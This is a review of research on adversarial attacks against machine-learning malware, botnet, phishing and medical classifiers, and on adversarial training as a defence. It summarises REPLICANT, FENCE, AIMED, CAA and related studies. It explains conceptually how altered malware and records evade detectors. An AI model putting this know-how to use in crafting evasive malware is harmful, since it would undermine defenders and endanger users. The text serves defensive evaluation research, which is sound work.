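The researchers split the apps at random, instead of training on older apps and testing on newer ones, to separate the effect of the attack from that of concept drift. They argued that this made the attacker's task harder, because a detector is likely to be more confident about apps that resemble its training data. Later evidence supports this argument. Using a different attack, McFadden and colleagues evaded detectors on 70.0% of malware from the detector's training year, 78.7% from the following year and 95.4% from three years later. However, the random split probably inflated the detectors' accuracy before the attack.

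The evidence that the malware still worked is weaker. The researchers installed each altered app on an emulator, a simulated phone, and confirmed that it started. They did not check whether it still stole data or did whatever else it was written to do. They argue that the transplanted code cannot interfere with the rest of the app because it never runs. This is persuasive, but it relies on the design of the attack, and nobody measured the result. The design also limits what the attack can evade, because a detector that watches the app while it runs would still see the original behaviour.

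The extended version of the study, published in a journal in 2025, uses 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and again finds that the attack evades both detectors. It replaces resistance to preprocessing with a constraint called "absent artifacts", which requires the edits to leave no telltale traces. It also tests adversarial training as a defence. Four of the same researchers contributed to a separate study of that defence. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier work often judged adversarial training against weak or unrealistic attacks, and that the protection it gives depends on how the data, the features and the type of classifier interact.

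### Newer detectors and a less informed attacker

REPLICANT, which McFadden and colleagues published in August 2026, drops the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge. The attacker can submit altered versions of an app up to 20 times and learns only whether the detector labels each one malware or benign. Beforehand, the attacker trains a substitute detector on separate data. A reinforcement-learning program then uses trial and error against the substitute to learn which fragments to add and when to submit.

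The targets were seven detectors, including DREBIN's classifier and Sec-SVM, each trained on three different sets of features. The apps dated from 2021 to 2024. Pairing every target with every substitute gave 1,764 combinations. On average, REPLICANT got 78.8% of the malware past the target, compared with 65.2% for the attack from the 2020 study and 59.4% for adding fragments at random under the same conditions. The random result suggests that much of an attacker's advantage comes from having a supply of benign code, even without a clever way to choose from it.

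When the substitute matched the target's design and features, REPLICANT's average evasion rate rose to 96.6%, with fewer than four submissions per app. Against Sec-SVM, REPLICANT reached 98.2% and the older attack 98.7%. Against a newer detector called DRMD, REPLICANT succeeded on 90.2% of samples and the older attack on only 25.2%. An evaluator who used only the older attack would have concluded that DRMD was fairly robust.

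These figures cover only malware that all seven detectors had recognised. Even without an attack, detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 63.8% of the malware from 2022. When the researchers labelled an app as malware only if it had four VirusTotal detections instead of two, the detectors missed less of the 2022 malware (46.9%), but REPLICANT's success rate rose to 94.1%.

REPLICANT's evidence is weaker than that of the 2020 study in one respect. McFadden and colleagues calculated each altered app's features from the known effects of the inserted fragments instead of building the app and extracting its features again. They excluded fragments that conflict with one another. But the 2020 study found that a fragment's side effects can vary from app to app, and that the tool for inserting fragments failed on at least a tenth of apps. Some of the evasions REPLICANT reports might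 therefore fail if the altered apps were built.

### What hardening protects against

McFadden and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training. In each of 15 rounds, they attacked a detector with full access to it, added the successful examples to its training data and retrained it. For comparison, they hardened a second set of detectors the same way with the 2020 attack. The table gives the average success rate of each attack against the hardened detectors, again with full access.

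| Attack used for hardening | Success of REPLICANT | Success of the 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The 2020 attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The 2020 attack always picks the fragments that lower the score most, so it kept producing similar examples, and detectors trained on them remained vulnerable to other combinations. This kind of hardening did not help DREBIN's classifier, which both attacks still evaded on practically every sample. REPLICANT explores many combinations while it learns, which gave the detectors more varied examples. The protection was still uneven, and the 2020 attack evaded one of the detectors hardened with REPLICANT on 51.2% of samples.

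Hardening with REPLICANT also made the detectors worse at ordinary malware detection at first. In the first month of testing, it lowered their average F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed malware, from 80.4 to 74.8. Sec-SVM's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years, the average was slightly higher with hardening than without it, but both averages were below 30 because the detectors' performance declined so much over time.

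A more serious weakness appeared when the researchers hardened the detectors using half of the code fragments and then gave the attacker the other half as well. REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. In terms of the formal framework, the detectors had learned to resist one set of available transformations, and that protection largely disappeared when the set grew. An attacker can find new fragments in any benign app, so a test that uses a fixed collection may be a poor guide to next year's attacks.

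One response is to retrain detectors regularly. McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps and fresh adversarial examples. Over three years, the attack's average success rate was only 0.6%, but the attacker kept using the strategy it had learned at the start. Against hardened detectors that received no updates, the same strategy succeeded 0.1% of the time, while an attacker with full access to the hardened model succeeded 9.9% of the time. The 0.6% figure therefore probably understates the success rate of an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

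### When no successful variant exists

Defenders who rely on adversarial training need a supply of successful attacks, but Rullo argues in *Phantomware* (October 2026) that they cannot count on having one. A search for evasive malware may produce too few varied examples, or no successful ones at all. Edits that keep a program working may not affect the features the detector uses. The problem is worst early in a new malware campaign, when defenders have only a handful of samples and no well-trained detector to guide the search.

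This is consistent with the near-total success against DREBIN. That attack could draw on a large stock of benign code, and its target was a linear model with many negative weights. By contrast, no successful variant exists when the attacker can only add code and the classifier is monotonic.

Rullo's Phantomware avoids the search by generating artificial malware examples inside the detector's internal representation, where it can control how varied they are, and using them for further training. In experiments on real malware families, this improved the detection of unseen variants. The examples don't correspond to working programs, so the method relies on them still helping the detector recognize malware that could exist.

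## Botnet traffic and Windows malware: training on impossible inputs

Adversarial training needs many adversarial examples, and working malware is slow to produce. PGD can alter records far faster, but in security data the altered records usually describe things that cannot exist. Training on them could still be worthwhile if it also teaches a detector to resist attacks that are possible. In 2023, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether it does for botnet traffic, Windows malware and text, and the results differed by task.

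For each task, they trained one copy of a classifier on examples from a fast attack and another on the same number of examples from a realistic attack, meaning one designed to produce only possible inputs. They then ran the realistic attack against both copies and the original classifier. The table gives the average time each attack took to produce one example.

| Task | Cheap attack | Realistic attack | Ratio |
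|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.15 s | 0.57 s or 0.70 s (two attacks) | 3.8 or 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | 0.12 s | 0.95 s | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | 0.002 s | 45.3 s | 22,650 |

At these speeds, 1,500 altered malware files take about 19 hours, while 1,500 PGD records take three seconds. Realistic attacks also take more engineering, because someone has to work out which edits keep a program working and then run the altered malware on an isolated machine so that it does no damage.

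### Keeping a botnet record consistent

The botnet data come from CTU-13, a set of 13 recordings made on a Czech university's network. They mix ordinary campus traffic with traffic from machines infected by known botnets. Dyrmishi and colleagues used three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut, because each appears in at least two recordings, so they could train on some recordings and test on another.

In *FENCE* (2019), Chernikova and Oprea describe the features and the realistic attack. Each record summarises one minute of traffic on 17 common ports, the numbered channels that separate web traffic from email and other services. For each port, the record gives the total, minimum and maximum of quantities such as bytes sent and connection length. An attacker can change 432 of the resulting 756 features by sending extra traffic.

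FENCE treats all the features of one port as a family and changes them together. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the changeable feature with the largest gradient, and so the port it belongs to.
2. Add a fixed number of connections on that port, and move the family's main feature, the number of packets sent, in the direction the gradient indicates.
3. Update the rest of the family to match. For example, the bytes must fit into the packets, which hold at most 1,500 bytes each, and the minimum and maximum must take the new connections into account.
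4. If the record has now moved further than the perturbation budget allows, halve the change and update the family again.

Suppose a machine made three connections on a port and sent 200, 300 and 700 bytes. The record shows a total of 1,200, a minimum of 200 and a maximum of 700. If FENCE adds a connection of 1,000 bytes, the total becomes 2,200, the maximum rises to 1,000 and the minimum stays at 200.

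FENCE only adds traffic, so the botnet's existing activity continues. In one example, 12 extra connections were enough to make the classifier label a malicious record benign.

Chernikova and Oprea also tried a standard attack that ignores the constraints, and repaired its results afterwards. On a second dataset, which describes web domains that a company's computers contacted, this method fooled the detector on 2 of 412 malicious domains, while FENCE succeeded on 98.3%. The botnet repairs by Simonetto and colleagues had failed in the same way.

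An attack can be hard to carry out even when its numbers are consistent. For example, one altered domain record raises the domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge that an attacker could do this only by registering a domain and waiting.

### PGD training against FENCE

Dyrmishi and colleagues checked the altered botnet records against a list of known constraints. Every record altered by FENCE satisfied the constraints, and none altered by PGD did. They then trained neural networks on each kind of record and attacked the networks with FENCE.

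The table below gives ROC AUC without an attack and robust accuracy on botnet records only. ROC AUC is the percentage chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen botnet record a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so a perfect detector gets 100 and guessing gets 50.

| Botnet | ROC AUC, ordinary training | ROC AUC, PGD training | ROC AUC, FENCE training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, PGD or FENCE training |
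|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 97.54 | 97.30 | 96.61 | 0% | 100% |
| Rbot | 63.52 | 63.52 | 59.64 | 84.85% | 100% |
| Virut | 79.96 | 78.75 | 71.91 | 70.84% | 100% |

Training on impossible records protected the detectors as well as training on possible ones, and it harmed ordinary performance less. The botnet result appears as 99.70% in one place in the paper's text, so the perfect scores may be slightly rounded. The test was harder than the training in one respect, because FENCE took 100 steps per record in the test and only five during training.

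Neris provides the best evidence, because its detector worked well before the attack and then failed on every record. The Rbot detector was poor to begin with, and its robust accuracy of 84.85% is not a good guide to how much botnet traffic it would stop. In the study's threat model, the attacker starts from records that the detector has caught, so robust accuracy excludes the ones it had already missed. Suppose the detector catches 33 of 120 botnet records before the attack and 28 afterwards. Its robust accuracy is 28 ÷ 33, or 84.85%, but 92 of the 120 records get through.

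A detector that flagged everything would also have a robust accuracy of 100%. The ROC AUC figures make it unlikely that the hardened detectors flag everything, but they don't show how many false alarms the detectors raise at the threshold in use.

A larger concern is that the protection may not extend beyond FENCE, which is a gradient-based attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test the hardened botnet detectors against a genetic search, which had succeeded where gradient attacks failed in the 2021 botnet experiments. Adversarial training also does not always give full protection against FENCE itself. After Chernikova and Oprea trained their domain detector on FENCE examples, the attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time.

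### Windows malware

The malware detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of decision trees, in this case 100. It used 24,222 features of Windows program files, such as which outside functions a program imports and how often each byte value occurs. The data contained 8,792 malicious and 8,792 benign files. Half the benign files were packed, meaning compressed or encrypted, so that the forest could not simply treat packing as a sign of malware.

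AIMED, the realistic attack, is a genetic algorithm that makes up to ten edits to the malware file itself. It runs the edited file in a sandbox (an isolated test system) to check that it still works, then submits it to the detector.

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared AIMED with PGD and with MoEvA2, a genetic search over feature values, which they ran with and without constraints. One constraint was that the number of listed imports a file uses cannot exceed its total number of imports. They used 1,500 malware samples to create training examples with each attack. They measured robust accuracy on malware that the detector had caught before AIMED altered it.

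| Examples added in training | Share that obeyed the constraints | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| Genetic search, no constraints | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| Genetic search, with constraints | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The test used about 1,070 malware files, so the gain from PGD amounts to roughly six files. Using 6,000 of the easily generated examples instead of 1,500 did not help. Only training on files generated by AIMED made a real difference.

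The constrained search is the most instructive failure because its records satisfied every rule on the list, yet training on them was no better than adding no records. The search was also slow, taking 36 seconds per example.

### Why the results differ

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing how the attacks move a record. They measure direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their measure of size, which they call aggressiveness, is

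size = distance the attack moved the record ÷ distance from the original record to the nearest correctly classified benign one.

| Data | Similarity of PGD's direction to the realistic attack's | Size, PGD | Size, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

On the botnet data, PGD moved records in nearly the same direction as FENCE. Both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent on port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. PGD changed every other available feature too, but only slightly. A detector trained on PGD's records therefore learned to resist the main change FENCE makes.

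On the malware data, the attacks had much less in common. PGD changed almost every feature, and the genetic search changed little besides the byte frequencies. AIMED changed the byte frequencies and many of the features that record imported functions, 266 of them in every file it produced.

The overlap in features is the most convincing part of this account, and the evidence on the size of the changes is weaker. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the botnet attacks as similarly aggressive, but on Neris and Virut FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD. AIMED's average of 42.26 on malware is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives a standard deviation of zero for AIMED and 629.34 for the constrained search, whose mean is only 0.02. The two standard deviations are probably swapped, in which case a few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average.

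The results for text only partly fit this explanation. The unrealistic attack misspelled words, while the realistic ones replaced them with synonyms. Both kinds changed the text in similar directions and by similar amounts, but training on misspellings raised robust accuracy on offensive tweets only from 11.56% to 19.2%, compared with 43.21% for training on synonyms. The synonym attacks may also be less realistic than assumed in the study. *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (Dyrmishi, 2024) reports a later survey of 378 people and concludes that existing text attacks are impractical where people read the altered text.

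A random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow, so in the malware experiment the researchers ran PGD on a neural network with the same ROC AUC and trained the forest on the results. This limits what the experiment can prove, because records that fool the network may not fool the forest, and training on them would then help it little. The mismatch cannot fully explain the poor results, though, because the genetic search needs no gradient and did no better.

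The other limitation is that the best defence was trained and tested on the same attack, AIMED. Since AIMED changes 266 features every time, the forest may have learned to recognise its traces without becoming much harder to evade by other means. McFadden and colleagues found that Android detectors hardened with one attack on real programs remained far more vulnerable to another. The Windows experiment included no second attack that could have revealed a similar weakness.

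### A commercial antivirus component

A later experiment avoided using a substitute network. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a component of a well-known antivirus product that is itself a neural network, so gradient-based training could work on it directly. The network takes as input reports of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran.

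Their alternative starts with a list of changes that don't stop a program from working. The program can open an extra file, for instance, or use a different file name, as long as the new name replaces the old one throughout the report. A reinforcement-learning attacker learns which of these changes evade the detector, and the detector then trains on the altered reports. After 15 rounds, the researchers trained a new attacker from scratch and tested it on malware they had held back.

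| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Possible changes only | 0% | 1.6% |

Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 99%. The new attacker used the same list of changes as the one in training, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would handle other changes. The researchers also used only three malware families, chosen because they still perform malicious actions without a network connection.

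Even so, the experiment suggests a way to shorten training. An attacker has to build a working program, but a defender only needs to know how a possible edit would change the features. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited the reports directly, which took about 45 hours per training session. They estimate that rerunning every altered program would have taken about seven years.

This seems to conflict with the failure of the constrained search in the 2023 study, which also worked on features alone. The difference is probably where the changes came from. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues began with actions a program can take and worked out their effect on the report. The constraints on the Windows files only excluded certain inconsistent values, and the search then settled on features that were easy to change.

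### Contrary results on Android

Bostani and colleagues criticise the 2023 study for testing its malware detector against a single attack. In their own experiments on Android malware, they trained some detectors on impossible records from PGD and from JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential features. For comparison, they trained others on working apps from EvadeDroid, which works without inside knowledge of the detector, and from the code-transplanting attack that Pierazzi and colleagues published in 2020.

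They also correct for a common source of flattering scores. When a test limits the number of changes, even an unhardened detector withstands some attacks, and training deserves no credit for that. They therefore calculate

robustness from training = H − (L − U),

where H is the hardened detector's robust accuracy under the limited attack, and L and U are the unhardened detector's robust accuracy under the limited and unlimited attacks. If H is 70%, L is 40% and U is 10%, training accounts for 40 points. AIMED's limit of ten edits may similarly explain part of the 76.25% that the Windows detector scored before any hardening. The correction would take the same amount off each hardened Windows detector, so their order would not change.

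The next table gives the corrected scores for deep neural networks with a limit of 50 changes. One feature set was large and mostly zeros, and the other was small and dense.

| Features | Trained on | Against the 2020 attack | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large set | PGD | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| Large set | JSMA | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| Large set | 2020 attack | 63.6% | 0.5% |
| Small set | PGD | 55.7% | 60.0% |
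| Small set | JSMA | 59.6% | 66.1% |
| Small set | EvadeDroid | 94.3% | 85.5% |

With the large set, training on working apps from the 2020 attack gave good protection against that attack and almost none against EvadeDroid. Training on the impossible records from JSMA protected against both. Anyone who tested only against the 2020 attack would have chosen the wrong defence, and the AIMED experiment could have led to the same mistake. But with the small set, training on possible inputs was clearly better, even against an attack the detector had not seen.

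Training on impossible records sometimes made detectors much worse on unaltered apps. A linear detector with the small feature set reached 84.9% against the 2020 attack after PGD training, compared with 45.1% after training on the attack itself. But PGD training cut its F1 score on unaltered apps from 71.3 to 51.8, while training on the 2020 attack left it at 70.9. The F1 scores of deep networks fell little or not at all. Bostani and colleagues also found that robustness tended to improve when training and the later attack changed the same features, which supports the explanation Dyrmishi and colleagues gave for the botnet result.

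### Cheaper versions of real attacks

Defenders can also train on a weakened version of a realistic attack. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues did this with neural networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. They used three attacks that keep the program working, and saved time by running each with less effort during training than in the final test. In the best case, this cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. The success rates of the other two attacks fell from 84% to 30% and from 26% to 6%.

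They also tried a low-compute method that overwrites influential bytes without regard to the file's structure, which would normally break the program. It gave some protection against all three attacks, whereas random edits that kept the program working gave none. So training on impossible inputs can help with Windows malware too, at least for this type of detector. But Bostani and colleagues note that the method made ordinary detection significantly worse, and a follow-up paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, describes it as promising but far less effective.

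Training on one realistic attack sometimes protected against the others, reducing their success by up to 65%. A detector trained on all three came close to the best result against each attack. Even with the weakened attacks, Lucas and colleagues needed more than 140 parallel processes on 13 servers, and one pass through the training data took one to ten days.

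## Phishing, botnet and patient tables: one attack method across domains

An engineer has to program the relations between botnet features into FENCE by hand, and adapting it to loans or hospital records would require rewriting most of it. A group at the University of Luxembourg wanted a method that would work on any table of data once a tester had written down the rules. Simonetto and colleagues published the first version in 2021, and the group has since applied the approach to data on phishing pages, loans, botnet traffic, Windows malware and intensive-care patients.

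### Turning rules into numbers

The method starts with a small language for constraints. A value in this language can be a constant, a feature's current value, its original value before the attack, or the result of basic arithmetic on other values. A rule compares two values, or joins two rules with "and" or "or". One rule for the loan data is

(term = 36 or term = 60) and open accounts ≤ total accounts.

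Rules can include a record's original values, so a tester can limit how the record changes as well as what it ends up containing. For example, an attacker cannot reduce the number of connections in a botnet record, so a rule requires that number to be at least its original value.

The method then converts each rule into a penalty that measures how far a record is from obeying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
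|---|---|
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | Penalty 1 + penalty 2 |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | The smaller of the two penalties |

Suppose an altered loan record has 14 open accounts, 10 accounts in total and a term of 45 months. The rule "open accounts ≤ total accounts" gives a penalty of max(0, 14 − 10) = 4. The term must be 36 or 60 months, so its penalty is the distance to the nearer value, 45 − 36 = 9. The record therefore starts with a total penalty of 13. If the attack lowers the open accounts to 9, the first penalty becomes max(0, 9 − 10) = 0. Lowering them further would not reduce the total, because this penalty cannot fall below zero.

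A simple check only detects that a record is impossible, whereas the penalty also indicates which changes would help fix it. The penalty can still steer an attack in the wrong direction. For a loan term of 45 months, it falls fastest towards 36 months, even if only a 60-month term would fool the model.

### Gradient first, search second

The 2021 paper used the penalty in two attacks. The first, the version of PGD that subtracts the penalty from the loss, had little success. The second, MoEvA2, is the genetic search that evaded the botnet detector on all 389 flows. It evaluates each altered record by the model's score for the malicious class, the distance from the original record and the total penalty. An attack succeeds when the score is below the model's threshold, the distance is within the budget and the penalty is zero.

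MoEvA2 begins with many copies of the original record, which satisfies every rule because it came from a real object. As the copies evolve, the search favors records that no other record beats on all three quantities. It needs the model's scores but no gradient, so it also works on random forests. In 2021 it evaded random forests on 41.5% of the loan applications, 39.3% of the malware files, 31.9% of the phishing pages and 5.4% of the botnet flows.

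The search is slow, so Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, published in 2024, returned to the gradient attack and made four changes:

- The attack starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops improving.
- Each step keeps part of the previous step's direction.
- After each step, the attack repairs broken equalities. If a loan's monthly payment must equal a formula, the attack overwrites the payment with the formula's result.
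- The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, which reduces the risk of getting stuck among impossible records.

The older gradient attack succeeded on 132 records across 20 pairings of dataset and model. The new attack, CAPGD, succeeded on all of those and about 6,600 more.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD failed. The two attacks complement each other: CAPGD found 477 successes that MoEvA2 missed, and MoEvA2 found 953 that CAPGD missed. Running CAPGD first also saves time, since CAA took 10 seconds against one loan model and MoEvA2 alone took 50.

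### Similar accuracy, different robustness

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on four datasets:

| Data | Records | Features | Relations between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| Loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 |
| Botnet traffic (CTU-13) | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| Intensive-care patients | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |

The patient models predict whether an intensive care patient will survive. The attack starts from the records of patients who died and tries to make the model predict survival. For the other datasets, it starts from phishing pages, bad loans and botnet traffic.

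The researchers trained five neural network designs for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, the mechanism behind language models. RLN adjusts how strongly it restrains each weight, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME first learns by filling in missing values. Attacks could change each input by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. If features run from 0 to 1, this allows one feature to move by half its range or 25 features by a tenth each.

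The next table gives the share of records classified correctly before and after CAA. It includes all attacked-class records in the test, even those the model misclassified before the attack.

| Model | Phishing | Loans | Botnet | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% → 8.9% | 69.5% → 7.9% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 75.5% → 45.9% |
| RLN | 94.4% → 10.8% | 68.3% → 0.0% | 97.8% → 94.0% | 77.5% → 60.9% |
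| VIME | 92.5% → 49.5% | 67.0% → 2.4% | 95.1% → 40.8% | 72.3% → 50.3% |
| STG | 93.3% → 58.0% | 66.4% → 53.6% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 77.6% → 63.8% |
| TabNet | 93.4% → 11.0% | 67.4% → 0.4% | 96.1% → 0.0% | 79.7% → 5.3% |

On every dataset, the models had similar accuracy before the attack but very different robustness. On the patient data, TabNet was the most accurate of the five models and by far the easiest to fool. The attack also works on models other than neural networks. The accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used model that combines decision trees, fell from 80.4% to 38.0% on the patient data and from 97.4% to 27.3% on phishing pages.

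The botnet column may overstate robustness, because CAPGD never succeeded on that data and the search had only 100 rounds. With 1,000 rounds, RLN's robust accuracy fell from 94.0% to 0.0% and VIME's from 40.8% to 0.2%. TabTransformer and STG stayed at about 95%, but RLN's drop shows that a model can score high only because the attack stopped too early.

Simonetto and colleagues also tested whether the number of rules explained CAPGD's failure. Of the 360 botnet rules, 324 compare minimums, maximums and totals. When CAPGD had to obey only a random tenth of these 324 rules, it cut VIME's robust accuracy to 11.3%. With half of them, robust accuracy was 93.2%, and with all 324 it was 95.1%, the same as with no attack. The rules blocked CAPGD's gradient attack but gave VIME almost no protection against a longer search.

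### How ignoring the rules changes the ranking

The same three researchers used CAA in *TabularBench*, which also reports results for attacks that ignore the rules. The benchmark counts every impossible record as a failed attack. The table gives robust accuracy for models with ordinary training.

| Model | Phishing, rules ignored | Phishing, rules obeyed | Patients, rules ignored | Patients, rules obeyed |
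|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1% | 10.8% | 77.1% | 60.9% |
| TabTransformer | 82.5% | 8.9% | 74.6% | 45.9% |
| STG | 59.6% | 58.0% | 77.3% | 63.8% |
| VIME | 53.3% | 49.5% | 71.3% | 50.3% |
| TabNet | 29.9% | 11.0% | 73.1% | 5.3% |

On phishing, RLN and TabTransformer ranked first and second when the attack was not bound by the rules, but they ranked in the bottom two when it was. A buyer who relied on the first test would have rejected STG, the strongest model, and chosen one that an attacker could evade on most pages.

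The patient rankings changed less. STG and RLN came first and second in both tests, although the first test put all five models within about six points of each other and gave no sign of TabNet's near-total failure in the second. Across all patient models with ordinary training, including those trained with extra synthetic data, the two kinds of robustness had a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.15 for loans. Testing without the rules was therefore unreliable for both patients and loans, but more misleading for loans.

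(One table in *TabularBench* gives STG's robust accuracy on patients as 50.3%. The benchmark's detailed results and the CAA paper both give 63.8%.)

### Defences that label everything as dangerous

Adversarial training with ordinary PGD raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy on loan data from 7.9% to 70.3%, and VIME's on botnet traffic from 40.8% to 94.0%. The gains on patient data were mostly smaller. TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 45.9% to 65.1%, RLN's from 60.9% to 66.6% and VIME's from 50.3% to 52.1%.

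Some of the models with the most impressive robustness scores were useless. Adversarial training appeared to raise TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing from 11.0% to 91.8%. But in the detailed results of *TabularBench*, the hardened model has an overall accuracy of only 70.0%, which means it flags about 59% of legitimate pages as phishing.

The results on patient data were more extreme. When the researchers combined adversarial training with synthetic patients from a generator called CTGAN, three of the five designs reached a robust accuracy of 100% by predicting that every patient would die. An attack cannot make such a model predict survival, but the model is right about only 9% of patients. *TabularBench* leaves such collapsed models out of its main charts, while the CAA paper lists the three perfect scores among its results for stronger defences.

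Reports of robust accuracy therefore need to include a measure of false alarms. Among the patient models that still worked, RLN with adversarial training and a different generator had a robust accuracy of 71.1% and an overall accuracy of 75.6%.

### Security records and patient records

Giving CAA more resources had very different effects on the botnet and patient data. The table shows robust accuracy with the standard settings, with ten times as many search rounds, and with ten times the distance limit.

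| Data and model | Standard | Longer search | Larger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, RLN | 94.0% | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| Botnet, VIME | 40.8% | 0.2% | 34.0% |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Patients, RLN | 60.9% | 56.7% | 2.2% |
| Patients, VIME | 50.3% | 48.7% | 8.4% |
| Patients, STG | 63.8% | 61.6% | 7.8% |

The difficulty in attacking botnet traffic is finding a record that obeys 360 rules, and allowing a larger distance hardly helps. Valid patient records are easier to find, and the result depends mostly on how far the attack may move from the original record. The number of rules probably matters more here than whether the data come from security or healthcare. Phishing pages have only 14 rules, and STG's robust accuracy on them fell to 43.7% with the longer search and to 0.0% with the larger distance.

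The distance limit is also harder to justify for patients than for botnets. A botnet operator can send very different traffic and still run a botnet, so the correct label stays the same. But a large change to a patient's measurements may describe someone who is more likely to survive, in which case the model would be right to change its prediction. The larger limit would let 25 features move across their entire range, if features run from 0 to 1.

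The threat model for patients is also less clear. The researchers specify which botnet features an attacker can change, and they list 19 loan features that an applicant cannot change. For patients, they describe 30 linear relations but no fixed features, and they don't explain who would alter the record or how. With only one row per patient, they also can't test whether a vital sign could have changed so quickly, because that requires readings over time. The patient results are useful for comparing models, but they are weak evidence of how often a real attack on a hospital would succeed.

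### A medical questionnaire with 247 rules

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) used a much longer list of medical rules. Liu attacked AdaptiveFS, which asks up to eight questions, choosing each based on the previous answers, and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu trained it on 50 features, including age, sex, body mass index (BMI), smoking and difficulty walking, from a US health survey with 182,630 records.

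The 247 rules fall into five categories: physiological limits, correlations, conditions, consistency over time and demographic validity. One condition requires a pregnant person to be female and aged 15 to 50. If an altered record breaks a rule, a solver changes the invalid values to the nearest permitted ones.

Liu ran six white-box attacks, each at seven budgets, on data from 1,000 people whom the model had classified correctly. The table shows the share of predictions that changed.

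| Attack | Average over seven budgets | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 33.1% | 18.4% | 57.4% |
| PGD | 44.6% | 23.2% | 71.8% |
| AutoAttack (combines several attacks) | 64.7% | 36.5% | 91.1% |

The averages are a poor measure of the risk because they include very large changes to the inputs. Liu scaled every feature from −1 to 1 and used budgets from 0.1 to 2.0, the largest of which lets a feature move from one end of its range to the other. Success rose with the budget, so it was lowest at 0.1, which let age change by a little over three years.

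Even those figures are uncertain. Most of the 50 features are yes/no answers or categories, and changing a "no" by 0.1 produces a value between "no" and "yes", which no one could enter on a questionnaire. The paper doesn't describe rounding such values.

Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible examples. This means that 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and budget passed an initial check of physiological limits, not that 97.6% of the altered records were plausible. Liu also describes the examples as imperceptible to clinicians, but the evidence for plausibility comes from the rules themselves, and the study reports no review by doctors.

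Some of the rules would reject real patients. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for people under 60, although many of them have higher readings. Another requires anyone with the lung disease COPD to have smoked or worked with harmful substances, but some people with COPD have done neither. The correlation rules are hard to apply because a correlation describes a group and cannot be calculated from one person's answers.

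Other rules cannot apply because they concern blood pressure and glucose, which are not among the 50 features. Four of the features appear to be yes/no columns for different answers to a single question about general health, so at most one can be "yes". None of the paper's example rules covers this.

A more basic problem is that a large change to a record can also change the correct prediction. In one of Liu's examples, a person's age goes from 20 to 60. Liu accepts that a clinician would easily notice this, and includes such changes to represent extreme cases and online questionnaires that nobody checks. The new age is within the permitted range, and a 60-year-old with the same other answers could well exist. But the record now describes a different person, whose risk of dying within four years is higher, so a model that changes its prediction from low risk to high risk may be right.

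This probably affects many of the results. Only 4.5% of the people in the survey died within four years, so most of the 1,000 attacked records probably belonged to low-risk people whom the attack tried to make look high-risk. A change of 40 years needs a budget of about 1.2, and two of the seven budgets are large enough.

The test must also compare the altered record with the original, as the Luxembourg language allows, because rules about the altered record alone cannot solve this. A tester could require age and sex to stay the same, and allow BMI to change by no more than a plausible measuring or reporting error.

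### One change for many records

The attacks so far calculate a separate change for each record. Nishad and colleagues look for a single change that works on many records, including ones the attacker has never seen. This is a different threat because the attacker can search once and reuse the result. Their method also adjusts a separate weight for each rule during the search, whereas the Luxembourg penalty adds the rules together. They report success rates 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points above the strongest earlier method, and running times at least 45 times shorter.

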